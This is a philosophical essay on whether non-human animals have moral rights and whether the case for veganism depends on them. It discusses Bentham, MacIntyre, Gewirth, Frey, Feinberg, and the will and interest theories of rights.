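# Moral rights, non-human animals, and whether the case for veganism depends on them

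## What a moral right is and what it would mean for veganism to depend on one

Moral rights are claims that a being has on others whether or not any law or custom recognises them. Most people believe that humans have some, such as a right not to be tortured. Philosophers have argued, especially since the 1970s, about whether other animals have moral rights too. The dispute has practical importance because people kill very large numbers of animals for food, and vegans think they should stop. Whether the case for veganism depends on animals having moral rights is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

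### Whom a man wrongs when he beats a dog

When a man in a bad temper beats a dog, nearly everyone thinks he acts wrongly, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whom he wrongs.

Anyone who thinks the man may wrong the dog believes that the dog may have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and that a person can therefore wrong it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* gives nearly the same definition, and separates moral status from the ability to recognise moral claims. A baby recognises no moral claims, but a person can certainly wrong a baby. Philosophers call a being that can have duties an "agent" and a being that others can wrong a "patient". The man is both, while the baby is only a patient. If the man can wrong the dog, the dog is also only a patient.

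He may instead wrong the dog's owner. Animals are property in law, so if the dog belongs to a neighbour, beating it damages the neighbour's property, much as scratching their car would. But this complaint disappears if the dog is a stray or the neighbour doesn't mind, and most people would still disapprove of the beating.

Or he may wrong nobody in particular. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, discussed a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant said the man "does not fail in his duty to the dog, for the dog cannot judge". He still thought the act was bad, because cruelty to animals hardens a person in his dealings with people, and the man has a duty to mankind to keep his humane feelings alive. On this account, there is something wrong with the beating, but neither the dog nor any particular person can complain of it.

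These answers differ on whether the duty is directed, meaning that somebody owes it to a particular being. Kant's duty concerns the dog, but the man does not owe it to the dog. *Animal Rights*, a survey chapter for the *Palgrave Handbook on the Philosophy of Rights*, describes the same contrast as one between duties to animals and duties about them. Some duties concerning humans are also undirected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005, revised 2025) gives the example of charity, where a rich person who gives nothing away may do wrong but does not wrong any specific poor person. When someone breaks a directed duty, there is a victim, and the wrongdoer normally owes that victim an apology and some compensation. If the victim is a dog, an apology is not much use, but veterinary care might be.

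### From duties to rights

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) worked out the standard account of how rights are built, and one piece of it is enough for present purposes. He called it the claim:

*A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.*

An employee has a claim that her employer pay her wages, which is just to say that the employer has a duty to her to pay them. The claim and the duty are one relation described from its two ends. Some claims hold against a single person, as this one does. Others hold against everybody: a child's claim not to suffer abuse matches a duty in every other person, and it does not depend on anyone's having signed or promised anything. If the dog has a claim of that kind against beatings, then the man has a duty to the dog, and so does everyone else, the owner included. If only the neighbour has a claim, the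 man's duty is to the neighbour. (In Hohfeld's scheme a claim comes with every directed duty, though some philosophers think that certain duties between friends or relatives come without a right.)

Hohfeld's definition doesn't specify how strong the duty is. I might have a claim that you water my houseplants, but almost anything could override it. Most people who talk about moral rights mean something stronger. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they override ordinary social aims, such as making a country richer. A moral right, then, is a claim that holds whatever the law or local custom may be, and that benefits to others do not easily override. Theorists disagree about whether rights exist to protect the holder's interests or to give the holder control over other people's duties, and the answer affects whether a dog could have rights.

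Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, a moral right may be overridden, even for humans. An absolute right may never be overridden. Alan Gewirth thought there was at least one, the right not to become the victim of a homicidal project. Others think even that right may be overridden if this is the only way to prevent a great many deaths. They consider it a threshold right, which may be overridden when enough is at stake.

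This makes it useful to have two verbs. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification. The distinction comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights illustrates it with a pie cooling on a window sill. A starving man eats the pie. He was entitled to, given what he needed, but the pie belonged to someone else, and he should still apologise and pay for it if he can. He has infringed the owner's right and has not violated it. Now suppose that a large and placid dog lies across the only path to a drowning child, and the man hits it hard to make it move. If the dog has a right against being hit, he infringes that right with ample justification, and he may owe the dog some care afterwards. The man in a bad temper violates it. (Many writers say "violate" for both.)

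A legal right exists because a legal system grants it, and either a legal or a moral right can exist without the other. A dog might have a moral right not to be beaten in a country with no law on the subject. Animal Ethics' *Rights theories* points out that someone can deny that there are any moral rights and still campaign for legal ones as a good way of protecting animals. Utilitarians, who judge acts and institutions by their effects on everyone's well-being, have often reasoned like this about humans. Jeremy Bentham called natural rights "nonsense upon stilts", and utilitarians since have defended legal rights as a check on officials who would otherwise weigh harms and benefits in their own favour. Courts in Ecuador, India and Pakistan have recognised animal rights in law, though this doesn't settle whether animals have moral rights. A weaker British statute of 2022 requires regard for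 the welfare of sentient animals, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad to them, when the government assesses policy.

### Mattering without having rights

Many people think animals matter morally but have no rights, except perhaps a "right" to have their interests taken into account. This position is coherent, and a hypothetical case helps show how it differs from a belief in rights.

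A vet can take blood from a healthy dog and use it to make a serum that will save two hundred other dogs from a painful death. The needle hurts, and the donor will be sore for a day and get nothing in return.

If the dog matters but has no rights, the vet should give its soreness full weight, compare it with the two hundred lives, and go ahead, and she wrongs no one by doing so. The dog might instead have a right not to be hurt for the benefit of others. If that right is absolute, she must leave the dog alone, however many others die. If it is a threshold right, she may proceed once the benefit is large enough, and with a harm this slight the threshold could be quite low. Even then she infringes the dog's right, so she owes it amends, which she would not if it had no rights.

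The absolutist verdict looks silly here, which counts against absolute rights covering needle pricks but not much against threshold rights. The balance of plausibility may shift if the harm is worse. If the vet had to kill the donor to save three dogs, someone who only weighs interests would still approve, provided that all four dogs had about the same amount to lose and there were no side effects. Someone who believes in a right to life would refuse, unless the threshold were very low; *Animal Rights* mentions a hundred, a thousand and a million lives as possible thresholds. So the two positions can agree about minor harms that help others and still disagree about serious ones. They also agree about the man in a bad temper, whose beating benefits nobody. That agreement will matter for veganism, since much depends on whether farming is more like the beating or the vet's dilemma.

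### Veganism and the number of animals

Vegetarians don't eat meat or fish. Vegans also give up eggs, milk and honey, and generally avoid leather and other animal materials. The disagreement between them is more than a century old. *The Road To Veganism In Britain, 1909-1944*, from Faunalytics, a group that compiles research for animal advocates, reports that some British vegetarians were already refusing eggs and dairy between 1909 and 1912, and that the Vegetarian Society's journal recorded the controversy. The word "vegan" dates from 1944, when a breakaway group founded the Vegan Society.

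The Vegan Society's *Definition of veganism* describes it as "a philosophy and way of living" that seeks to exclude, "as far as is possible and practicable", all "exploitation of, and cruelty to, animals" for food, clothing or any other purpose. In diet, this means avoiding anything that comes wholly or partly from animals. The qualification about what is practicable allows for exceptions. For example, the society does not recommend that people avoid prescribed medicines, although medicines in Britain are tested on animals.

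This wording combines a practice with a reason for it. "Exploitation" is an accusation, and people who give up animal products for the climate or their own health need not make it. Faunalytics' *Defining Veganism* summarises a proposal to define veganism by the practice alone, partly because so many different beliefs can lead to it. The narrower definition is also better for asking whether veganism depends on rights, because including opposition to exploitation would partly answer that question in advance. So veganism here means avoiding animal products, including eggs and milk, as far as is practicable, and to defend veganism is to defend the claim that people who can do this ought to.

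The difference between vegetarianism and veganism also affects the arguments. An objection to killing animals does not obviously apply to eating eggs, since a hen does not have to die to produce them. It applies only given further facts, such as the egg industry's killing of male chicks.

The usual statistics leave out those chicks, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Even without them, 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, about 1.85 per cent more than the year before, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). That is nearly eleven animals for every person alive, and most were chickens.

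The FAO records fish by weight, so researchers estimate their numbers by dividing tonnages by typical body weights. Fishcount, a project that publishes such estimates, puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2022 at 133 billion (range 86 to 181 billion) and the number of farmed crustaceans at 630 billion (range 310 to 950 billion). Fishing fleets caught perhaps 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year on average between 2000 and 2019, and a large share became fishmeal and oil. Fish and crustaceans therefore make up most of the animals in question by number, although the philosophical literature mostly uses mammals as examples.

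### Three questions, and two senses of "depends"

There are three separate questions: whether moral rights exist, whether animals have them if humans do, and whether the case for veganism needs them. People often treat these as one question, but a "no" to any of them does not settle the matter. If there are no moral rights, humans have none either, yet torturing a human is presumably still wrong, and whatever explains that might also explain why beating a dog is wrong. If humans have rights and dogs have none, dogs may still matter in the weaker way that the vet's case illustrated.

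"Depends" is ambiguous as well. Someone who says that veganism depends on animal rights may mean that rights are necessary, so that the case for veganism fails if animals have none. A single sound argument for veganism that doesn't appeal to rights would refute this. *Animal Rights* contains the beginnings of such an argument. The chapter maintains that the great majority of farms harm animals unnecessarily, and that these practices need to change whether or not animals have rights. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out every farm. Someone who defends small farms with contented animals and painless slaughter could accept all of it and still eat meat.

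The other meaning is that rights are sufficient, so that if animals have them, people ought to be vegan. Animal Ethics reasons this way, arguing that using animals harms them too seriously to be compatible with respecting their rights. Neither claim implies the other. Rights could be enough to require veganism even if something else would also require it, and they could be necessary to the case for veganism without being enough to complete it.

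Whether they fall short depends partly on which rights animals have. If a hen's only right is a right not to suffer, a farmer who keeps her well and kills her painlessly has not violated it, but producing even "humane" meat would violate a right to life. A hen's right to life also gives anyone who might kill her a duty not to. A shopper who buys a chicken did not kill it, so a defender of veganism has to explain what the shopper's duty is and how it follows from the hen's right.

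## Whether moral rights exist

Some philosophers have thought that the only rights are those that laws and customs create. If so, a hen has no moral right to life, and neither does anyone else. But Jeremy Bentham, who made the most famous attack on moral rights, also wrote one of the most quoted passages in favour of protecting animals.

### Bentham on rights and on animals

Bentham (1748–1832), an English lawyer and utilitarian, argued in *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights* that natural rights do not exist. He was replying to the French National Assembly, which published a declaration in 1791 that every political association exists to preserve men's "natural and imprescriptible" rights, meaning rights that people have before there is any government and that no government can take away. Bentham thought that without government there are no laws, and without laws there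 is no property, security or right of any kind. People without government have excellent reasons to wish they had rights, he thought, but a reason for wishing is not a right: "want is not supply -- hunger is not bread." The Online Library of Liberty's *Jeremy Bentham on rights as a creation of the state alone* reproduces a passage in which he called rights "the fruits of the law, and of the law alone".

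Bentham also thought the doctrine was dangerous. He argued that if no government may ever repeal a right, people may rise against any government that tries, and the French had listed their rights so vaguely that nobody could tell when a government had done so. He preferred to keep each legal right as long as it benefited society on the whole, and abolish it when it no longer did.

Bentham's remark about bread is a good answer to anyone who infers a legal right from the need for one, but it is a weaker objection to moral rights. A starving woman has no bread, and perhaps no law entitles her to any. But if the baker owes her a loaf, she has a claim to it, because having a claim on someone just means that they owe you a duty. To rule this out, Bentham would have to show that nobody owes anybody anything until a legislature creates the duty. He doesn't argue for that, and mostly he just uses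 "right" to mean something enforced. The dispute may be partly verbal, since he had no objection to a "right" in the sense of a moral claim that rests on utility, though he thought the phrase "securities against misrule" was clearer.

Bentham rejected natural rights but still criticised laws. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he compared the legal position of animals with that of slaves. He hoped that animals would one day acquire the rights that only "the hand of tyranny" could have withheld from them, and said that the question to ask about them was whether they can suffer. Edmundson (2014) points out in *Do Animals Need Rights?* that Bentham meant legal rights. He would not have said that animals, or people, have a moral right to legal protection.

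According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022), Bentham's argument condemns many present practices, unless someone can find a difference between all humans and all other animals that excuses making only the animals suffer. Bentham himself ate meat and defended it in the same footnote. "We are the better for it, and they are never the worse," he wrote, because animals do not spend years dreading the future, and because death at human hands usually is, and always could be, quicker and less painful than a natural death. But he could find no reason for tormenting them. His 1825 *Letter to the editor of the Morning Chronicle* applied a similar test to medical experiments. He did not object to hurting dogs in an experiment with a definite purpose, a benefit to mankind and a fair prospect of success, but he had an "insuperable objection" to hurting them without these.

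Bentham's defence of eating meat is weaker than the rest of his argument. Farmers breed most of the land animals people eat, so the alternative to slaughter is usually not a slow death in the wild. A utilitarian should also count the pleasure an animal would have had if nobody had killed it, and an animal that loses several good years does seem worse off. Someone could therefore accept all of Bentham's principles, including his rejection of moral rights, and still refuse to eat meat.

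### MacIntyre's witches and Gewirth's proof

Alasdair MacIntyre objected instead that nobody had ever produced a good argument for natural rights. He wrote in a chapter of *After Virtue* (1981) that belief in such rights "is one with belief in witches and in unicorns". Church Life Journal's *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests* reprints the chapter with slight changes.

MacIntyre's case is partly historical. He said that no expression in Hebrew, Greek, Latin or Arabic meant "a right" until about 1400. He conceded that there might have been rights before then, and that the lack of a word would show only that no one could have known about them. His main reason for disbelief was that attempts to justify belief in rights had failed. Eighteenth-century writers called natural rights self-evident, but MacIntyre thought nothing was self-evident. Twentieth-century philosophers appealed to intuition,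 which he took as a sign that an argument had gone wrong. Ronald Dworkin admitted that he couldn't demonstrate the existence of the rights he defended, but said that a statement may be true even if nobody can demonstrate it. MacIntyre agreed, but replied that believers in unicorns could say the same. His argument doesn't much help utilitarians, because he considered utility a fiction too. He thought people value so many different kinds of thing that it makes no sense to add them up.

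Shrader-Frechette (2002), in *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability*, gives two replies. The political theorist Amy Gutmann objected that witches were part of an explanation of events that physics replaced with a better one. Nobody believes in rights because they explain events, so physics could hardly have refuted them. Shrader-Frechette adds that failing to prove something does not disprove it, since nobody in 1900 had good reasons to believe in neutrinos, which nevertheless exist. But nobody should have believed in neutrinos in 1900, and by the same reasoning nobody should believe in rights now, though nobody should rule rights out either.

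Gutmann's reply is better, but it leaves open what would count as a good reason for believing in a right. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) started from the fact that people already take themselves to have rights, and mean more by this than that others ought to behave in certain ways. She then looked for general principles behind the rights people claim. Philosophers usually support moral claims of any sort this way, and if the method is good enough elsewhere, MacIntyre was asking for too much. His view of slavery suggests that he was. He held that only theology or natural rights could justify condemning slavery as such, and since he thought there were no natural rights, theology was the only possible justification left. Anyone who is surer that slavery is wrong than that MacIntyre's standard of proof is right should probably doubt the standard.

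Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to meet the standard anyway. His argument concerns anyone who acts for a purpose, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out as a series of things that such an agent must accept:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
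4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

The first step holds even if the agent's aims are bad. A burglar thinks his burglary worth doing, and he can't do it, or anything else, without some control over his own behaviour and basics such as life and health. The last step relies on consistency. The agent's only ground for claiming rights at step 4 is that she has purposes she wants to achieve. Other agents have purposes too, so she must accept that they have the same rights. This would show that every rational agent has to believe in these rights, not that the rights exist, though Gewirth thought that made no practical difference.

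The problem lies between the second step and the fourth. A chess player may need her queen to win without thinking that her opponent ought not to take it, much less that he owes it to her to leave it alone. Unlike a win at chess, freedom is something she can't do without. This gives her a stronger reason to want other people not to interfere, but it doesn't obviously give them a duty to her. When MacIntyre criticised the argument, Gewirth answered in *A Brief Rejoinder* (1985) that the agent's "must" belongs to the ordinary language of practical advocacy, because the needs of action support it. That may be so, but people often advocate things that their listeners have no duty to provide.

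In *Rights and Virtues*, Gewirth also argued that MacIntyre's alternative, an ethics of virtues and traditions, allows morally opposite outcomes and needs human rights to decide between them. Even if he was right, this shows only that rights would be useful to MacIntyre, and Bentham had already pointed out that wanting rights is different from having them.

### Mill's definition and Frey's scepticism

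John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, thought that utilitarians could accept moral rights if they defined them properly. To have a right, he wrote, is "to have something which society ought to defend me in the possession of", whether by law or by education and public opinion. He differs from Bentham in using the word "ought": a slave has a right to freedom in Mill's sense as long as society ought to protect his freedom, even if the courts deny it. Mill thought that society ought to protect such things because protecting them does good.

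Mill's definition doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by "a right". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believers who say that God has a right to command his creatures, but presumably don't think that society should protect his power to do so. Its entry treats Mill's sentence as a proposal for how to use the word. On that reading, it is fairly easy to establish that rights exist, since some protections must do enough good to be worth providing. Mill wrote about what "a person" has, but his reasoning could extend to animals. In *A Defense of Bentham* he answered William Whewell, who had argued that humans share a tie of brotherhood with each other that they don't have with animals. Mill called Bentham's concern for animal pleasures and pains a "noble anticipation" of a better morality.

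The usual objection is that rights like these are too weak. Suppose framing an innocent man would prevent a major riot. If his right not to be punished is justified by the good such protections do, it is hard to see why it should hold when ignoring it would do more good.

Frey (1984), himself sceptical about moral rights, argued in *Utility and Rights* that rights play no part in an act-utilitarian's account of what makes acts right. She holds that an act is right or wrong solely because of its consequences. Since people miscalculate and give in to temptation, she can still tell them to respect rights. But if they became better at calculating, she could drop the rights without changing that account. Frey called such rights "appendage rights".

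The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare answered this by proposing that people use utilitarian reasoning to choose a set of general principles, some of which could confer rights, and then mostly follow them without calculating. Frey doubted that anybody could choose these principles. To decide between "keep promises" and "keep important promises", for example, one would have to estimate what would happen if people generally accepted each principle, across all the kinds of promises they are likely to make. It is easier to estimate the effects of breaking one promise. So a utilitarian who can see that breaking a particular promise would do more good has little reason to defer to a principle whose benefits are mostly guesswork.

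Frey concluded that utilitarians were better off without moral rights. He accepted legal and other institutional rights but objected to rights that are supposed to exist before any institution. He said philosophers bring such rights in by stipulation or intuition, while one interest group after another turns its wants into rights. He also thought moral rights added nothing, because a complete theory of right and wrong would already tell people how to act. In *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, Frey (1997) called appeals to moral rights "a recipe for deadlock".

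People make too many claims about rights, but they also make many silly claims about what is wrong, and nobody concludes that nothing is wrong. Rights also add something, because a theory that only classifies careless driving as wrong leaves out what the driver owes to the cyclist he injures. Frey could add this to his theory as a further duty. But a duty owed to the cyclist is a claim held by the cyclist, so Frey would be reintroducing rights under another name, though they might not be strong enough to outweigh a large benefit to others.

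### Nowheresville

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, tried to show what rights add by imagining Nowheresville, a place much like the real world except that hardly anyone has rights. To make the comparison fair, he filled it with as much benevolence, sympathy and pity as human nature allows. According to Pomona College's course notes *Feinberg on rights*, its people also have duties, in the sense that some acts are wrong. Later notes from Pomona College add that they punish or shame wrongdoers and can think that someone deserves a reward. But they lack the idea that anything is due to another person.

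In Nowheresville, Feinberg's imagined world without rights, a landlord might neglect a tenant's roof until it falls in. Her neighbours might agree that he acted wrongly, the authorities might fine him, and somebody might help her. But she couldn't demand a sound roof as something he owed her. Feinberg thought that the ability to make such claims is what distinguishes rights, and that people need it for their dignity and self-respect.

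Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect* questions the part about self-respect. Perhaps it would be enough for the tenant to be able to criticise her landlord. That seems plausible, especially if MacIntyre was right about the history of the word, since it would be odd if no ancient Greek had self-respect. The Greeks may, though, have made claims on each other without having a noun for them. Criticising the landlord also isn't quite the same as making a claim on him, because anyone walking past the house can criticise him, but only the tenant can insist on the repair as her due or let him off.

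Bentham would have said that all this gives the people of Nowheresville a reason to wish for rights. Feinberg could reply with a definition from another essay, *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, where he calls a moral right a claim that the principles of an enlightened conscience call on others to recognise. On that definition, the tenant has a right if there are good enough reasons to recognise her claim, even if nobody in Nowheresville has noticed it. The thought experiment would then describe a society that is ignorant of rights, rather than one without them.

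It also raises a difficulty about animals, since a hen, like a baby, can't demand anything as her due. Feinberg still thought animals could have rights. *Feinberg's Two Concepts of Rights* (2005) finds a fundamental tension between his theory of what rights are and his account of who can hold them.

### Status and results

Feinberg's definition does not settle which claims deserve recognition. According to status theories, people have rights because of the kind of beings they are. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasoned that a person's body and mind are parts of him, so it is fitting that he should have the main say over what others do to them. Denying him this would, on Quinn's view, be an indignity even if it did more good overall. Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good result, even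 when that result is fewer violations of rights.

This explains why nobody may frame the innocent man, but it is hard to say why a person's nature should have this effect. Thomas Nagel, who defends a status theory, admits that this has proved extremely difficult to explain, and Bentham complained long before that natural rights were "so much flat assertion". Nagel also accepts that some evils are bad enough to justify torturing an innocent person to prevent them. A status theorist then has to explain why results count when enough is at stake but not otherwise.

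Instrumental theories justify rights by what those rights achieve. Mill's version adds up benefits across society, but others need not. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that a person has a right when some interest of hers is reason enough to put others under a duty. Her interest in education grounds her right to it, whatever the effect on the total benefit to society. This avoids the worst part of the riot problem, because the innocent man's right no longer depends on whether protecting him is best for everyone. A theorist who may appeal to any interest can cheat by starting with the rights she wants and working backwards. Each proposed right therefore needs careful checking, but the risk is hardly a reason to reject them all.

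Raz's account assumes the least of these, only that one person's interest can sometimes be enough to make another person owe her something. Anyone who believes that a torturer wrongs his victim because of what the torture is like for the victim already accepts roughly that. This won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that no act is wrong, but such a sceptic would also reject a duty to be kind to animals. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some moral rights exist, while leaving open how easily other considerations can override them.

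### Which denials would leave humans with rights

If this is mistaken and one of the sceptics is right, most of the scepticism applies to a meat-eater's own rights as much as to those of animals. If only law creates rights, neither a farmer nor his pig has any until a legislature grants them, and it could grant them to either. MacIntyre was arguing against human rights, and if every argument for rights has failed, animal rights are equally unsupported. A utilitarian who reduces rights to useful protections has to do so for humans and animals alike. Frey argued separately that animals lack interests of the kind that rights require, but his claim that moral rights are superfluous doesn't depend on that argument.

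Conventionalists hold that people have a right only where some practice recognises it, whether or not the practice is a law. The philosopher Rex Martin defined a right as "an established way of acting". MacIntyre argued along similar lines, comparing modern talk of rights with the Polynesian use of "taboo" after people had forgotten the customs that once gave the word its sense. Strictly, conventionalists deny that there are moral rights, since a moral right is supposed to hold whatever the local custom. The conventional rights they accept instead tend to favour humans, because nearly every society recognises that its members have some claim against being killed, while few recognise that pigs do.

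If rights depend on legal recognition, they are not strictly limited to humans. Courts in a few countries have recognised rights in animals, so an animal could gain or lose a right by crossing a border.

The same is true of humans. Shrader-Frechette describes how, in August 2000, the Taliban government of Afghanistan closed bakeries in which widows made subsidised bread for the poor of Kabul. The government's reason was that women were not allowed to work there. The United Nations World Food Program had started the bakeries and paid the widows. Kabul's roughly 28,000 widows and their children were among the poorest people in the city. If rights exist only where a practice recognises them, and no practice in Taliban-run Kabul recognised a woman's right to earn a living, then closing the bakeries infringed no such right.

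A conventionalist might point to a wider practice, such as the United Nations' promotion of human rights. He then has to say why that practice counts in Kabul, where the people in power rejected it. If he says it counts because it is better, he is relying on a standard other than practice.

Alternatively, the conventionalist might admit that the widows had no right to work but say that the government ought to have given them one. This sounds more reasonable, but presumably the government ought to have done so because the women and their children would otherwise go hungry, which was true before anyone recognised a right to work. If that was enough for the government to owe them the chance to work, they already had what Feinberg and Raz would call a moral right. Animals go hungry too, so the reasons for recognising excluded people might also be reasons for recognising some animals. The conventionalist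 can't dismiss this by saying that society doesn't recognise animals, because Afghan society didn't recognise the widows either.

Gutmann and Shrader-Frechette cite laws and institutions, including the American constitutional amendment that gave women the vote, to show that a practice of human rights exists after all. But many of the people who campaigned for such changes said that women already had rights, which the existing practice denied. A conventionalist also has to say, strangely, that this claim was false when they made it and became true because they won. Someone who says today that a pig has a right not to be killed would likewise be mistaken, though her claim would become true if enough people came to agree with her.

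## What a being needs in order to hold a right

Even if people have moral rights, a pig might be the wrong sort of thing to have any. Feinberg thought it absurd to say that a rock has rights, even if people ought to handle certain rocks carefully. Philosophers disagree about whether a pig is more like a person or a rock in this respect, partly because they disagree about what rights do for their holders.

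### Rights as control over other people's duties

According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If a woman owns a bicycle, everyone else has a duty not to ride it, but she can release a friend from that duty by lending it to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a person in her position "a small scale sovereign". Kant held a version of the theory, and Hillel Steiner has defended it more recently.

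Pomona College's *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024) summarises one of Hart's examples, in which a man promises his friend that he will look after the friend's mother. The mother benefits if he keeps the promise, but Hart thought the right belonged to the friend, because only the friend can hold the man to it or release him from it. Hart also thought that rights add this control to a list of duties. The Ten Commandments impose duties without giving anyone a claim that she can press or waive. Feinberg's tenant in Nowheresville lacked a similar claim.

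A baby can't press a claim or give one up, and neither can a pig or a man in a coma, so the will theory implies that none of them has any rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children’s Rights* treats excluding some humans as an alleged defect of the theory. The theory also implies that nobody has a right she can't waive, but most people think the right not to be a slave is such a right.

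Hart accepted that babies and animals have no rights on the will theory. He wrote in 1955 that talk of their rights makes "an idle use" of the expression, because it is enough to say that people have duties not to mistreat them. Hart later disavowed the article, as Kurki notes in *Rights, Harming and Wronging* (2018). A will theorist can therefore condemn torturing a baby, and can make the duty as strict as she likes, but she has more trouble saying whom the torturer wrongs. If the baby has no claim, on Hohfeld's scheme the torturer owes it no duty. She could reply that some duties are owed to beings that have no rights. That is easier to believe, but it gives the baby nearly everything that most people mean by a right, and it might give a pig the same.

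Compensation causes a similar difficulty. Kurki points out that Western legal systems require people who wrongfully injure a child to pay compensation. It is hard to see why they would owe the child money if they had owed the child nothing before the injury.

Some will theorists answer that babies do have rights, which adults exercise for them. They then have to explain what makes the control the baby's rather than the mother's. If they say she must use it as the baby's right requires, they assume the right they were trying to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to avoid this sort of circle have struggled. If the mother may use the control as she pleases, the right looks like hers, and she could release herself from the duty not to hurt her baby. A farmer who exercised his pigs' rights on the same terms could release himself from the duty not to hurt them.

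### Rights as protection for interests

The interest theory says that rights protect their holders' interests, which makes it much easier to count babies as right-holders. It may also explain adults' rights better. Nieuwland (2020), in *Towards an interspecies health policy*, considers the right not to be tortured. Torture is wrong partly because it attacks a person's capacity to run her own life, as a will theorist can say, but also because of how it feels, and it presumably feels terrible to beings who never ran their own lives.

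Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* defends applying the interest theory to animals. Lawyers and trustees can act for babies, who can't sue for themselves, and he saw no reason why someone couldn't do the same for an animal. The usual objection is that an animal can't hire a lawyer or tell her what to do. Feinberg replied that some agents use their own judgment rather than merely passing on instructions, and that courts sometimes appoint a lawyer for a defendant who doesn't want one. If a trustee embezzled money left for a dog's care, a lawyer could press the dog's claim to it. She would avoid the will theorist's circularity, because she can work out what is good for the dog without first deciding what its rights are.

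The Taj Mahal's custodians look after it for the sake of people who value it, because nothing is good or bad for the building itself. Feinberg concluded that the beings that can have rights are those that have, or can have, interests. He thought he needed only one more premise to show that some animals actually do have rights, namely that people owe it to the animals to treat them humanely, for the animals' own sake. Kant would have rejected this premise, but Feinberg suspected that most people accept it.

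Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, thinks that, leaving aside companies and other artificial persons, a being can have rights only if its well-being has ultimate value, meaning value that doesn't derive from what it contributes to anything else. His example is a man who is deeply attached to his dog. Some people think the dog matters because the relationship enriches the man's life. For them the dog has the same standing as a work of art, and can't have rights. Others think the dog's well-being has ultimate value, just as the man's does, so they can believe that it has rights. Raz doesn't say which of them is correct. But the first view implies that the pain of strays doesn't matter, because they enrich nobody's life, and that seems wrong.

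The interest theory also has problems, since people often have an interest in something without having a right to it. If a man wins the lottery, his wife may have a strong interest in the payout, but she has no right to have the lottery pay him. Kurki discusses a woman called Mary who lives on social security and spends part of it at the only grocery in the area. The grocer benefits when the state pays Mary, and a careless interest theorist would have to say that he has a right to have the state pay her.

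Matthew Kramer, the legal philosopher who has done most to refine the theory, tests such cases by asking what someone would have to show to prove that the state had broken its duty. Showing that Mary didn't get her money would be enough, without mentioning the grocer. This test seems to give the friend's mother a right in Hart's example, since someone would prove that the man broke his promise by showing that he neglected her. Hart would have disagreed, but it doesn't seem too strange to say that the man owes her an apology as well.

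People can also have rights that their own interests don't explain. Raz admits that a journalist's interest in protecting her sources is not enough to put anyone under a duty, and he justifies her right by the public's interest in an independent press. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that this conflicts with Raz's definition, which requires the journalist's own interest to be sufficient. Kramer avoids this objection with a weaker requirement, and Bowen (2022) illustrates the difference in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*. On Raz's version, Ann has a right that Beth not hit her only if Ann's interests are weighty enough to justify Beth's duty. On a version like Kramer's, the duty only has to serve Ann's interests, and something else may justify it.

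This matters for animals because Kant thought a man's duty not to beat dogs exists for the sake of mankind. If he was right, a dog merely benefits from the duty, as the grocer benefits from Mary's social security. Raz says that animals have no rights if people's duties to them rest on considerations such as the people's own character. On Kramer's version, a dog might have a right anyway, since the duty still protects it. Raz's version seems better here, because it makes the dog's right depend on why the beating is wrong. But the dog's pain is a more obvious reason than the effects on how the man will treat people later, so the dog has a fairly good claim to a right on either version.

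The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan combines the will and interest theories. He suggests that a claim gives its holder whatever amount of control over another person's duty is good for her. Adults benefit from a lot of control, but a baby or a pig might be best off with none and could perhaps still have the claim.

### Frey's argument from language

None of this helps animals unless they have interests, and Frey argued in his 1980 book *Interests and Rights* that they don't. His argument goes roughly like this:

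1. Only beings with interests can have rights.
2. A being has interests only if it has desires.
3. It has desires only if it has beliefs.
4. To believe something is to hold a sentence true.
5. Animals have no language, so they don't hold any sentences true.
6. So animals have no beliefs, desires, interests or rights.

Frey's example of a desire was a book collector's wish for a Gutenberg Bible. The collector wants one because he believes he doesn't have one, and Frey took this to mean that the collector believes a sentence such as "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A cat doesn't believe that any sentence is true, so on this account it can't want things the way the collector does.

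A possible objection is that food is in a cat's interest whatever the cat believes. Frey answered that oil is in a tractor's interest in the same sense, and nobody thinks tractors have rights. Feinberg had already made a similar point about cars, which need petrol, though running out isn't bad for the car itself. Both also thought that desires involve something like belief. They disagreed about step 4, because Feinberg would have accepted a "brute expectation" that one thing will lead to another, which an animal can have without knowing any sentences.

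Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. A one-year-old who crawls behind the sofa to fetch a ball seems to believe that the ball is there, although she can't say so. If she had no beliefs until she had a language, it would be hard to explain how she learned one, since learning the word "ball" involves noticing that people say it when there is a ball around. Frey could easily deny that babies have moral rights, because he was sceptical about everyone's, but it would be much odder to deny that a baby wants anything.

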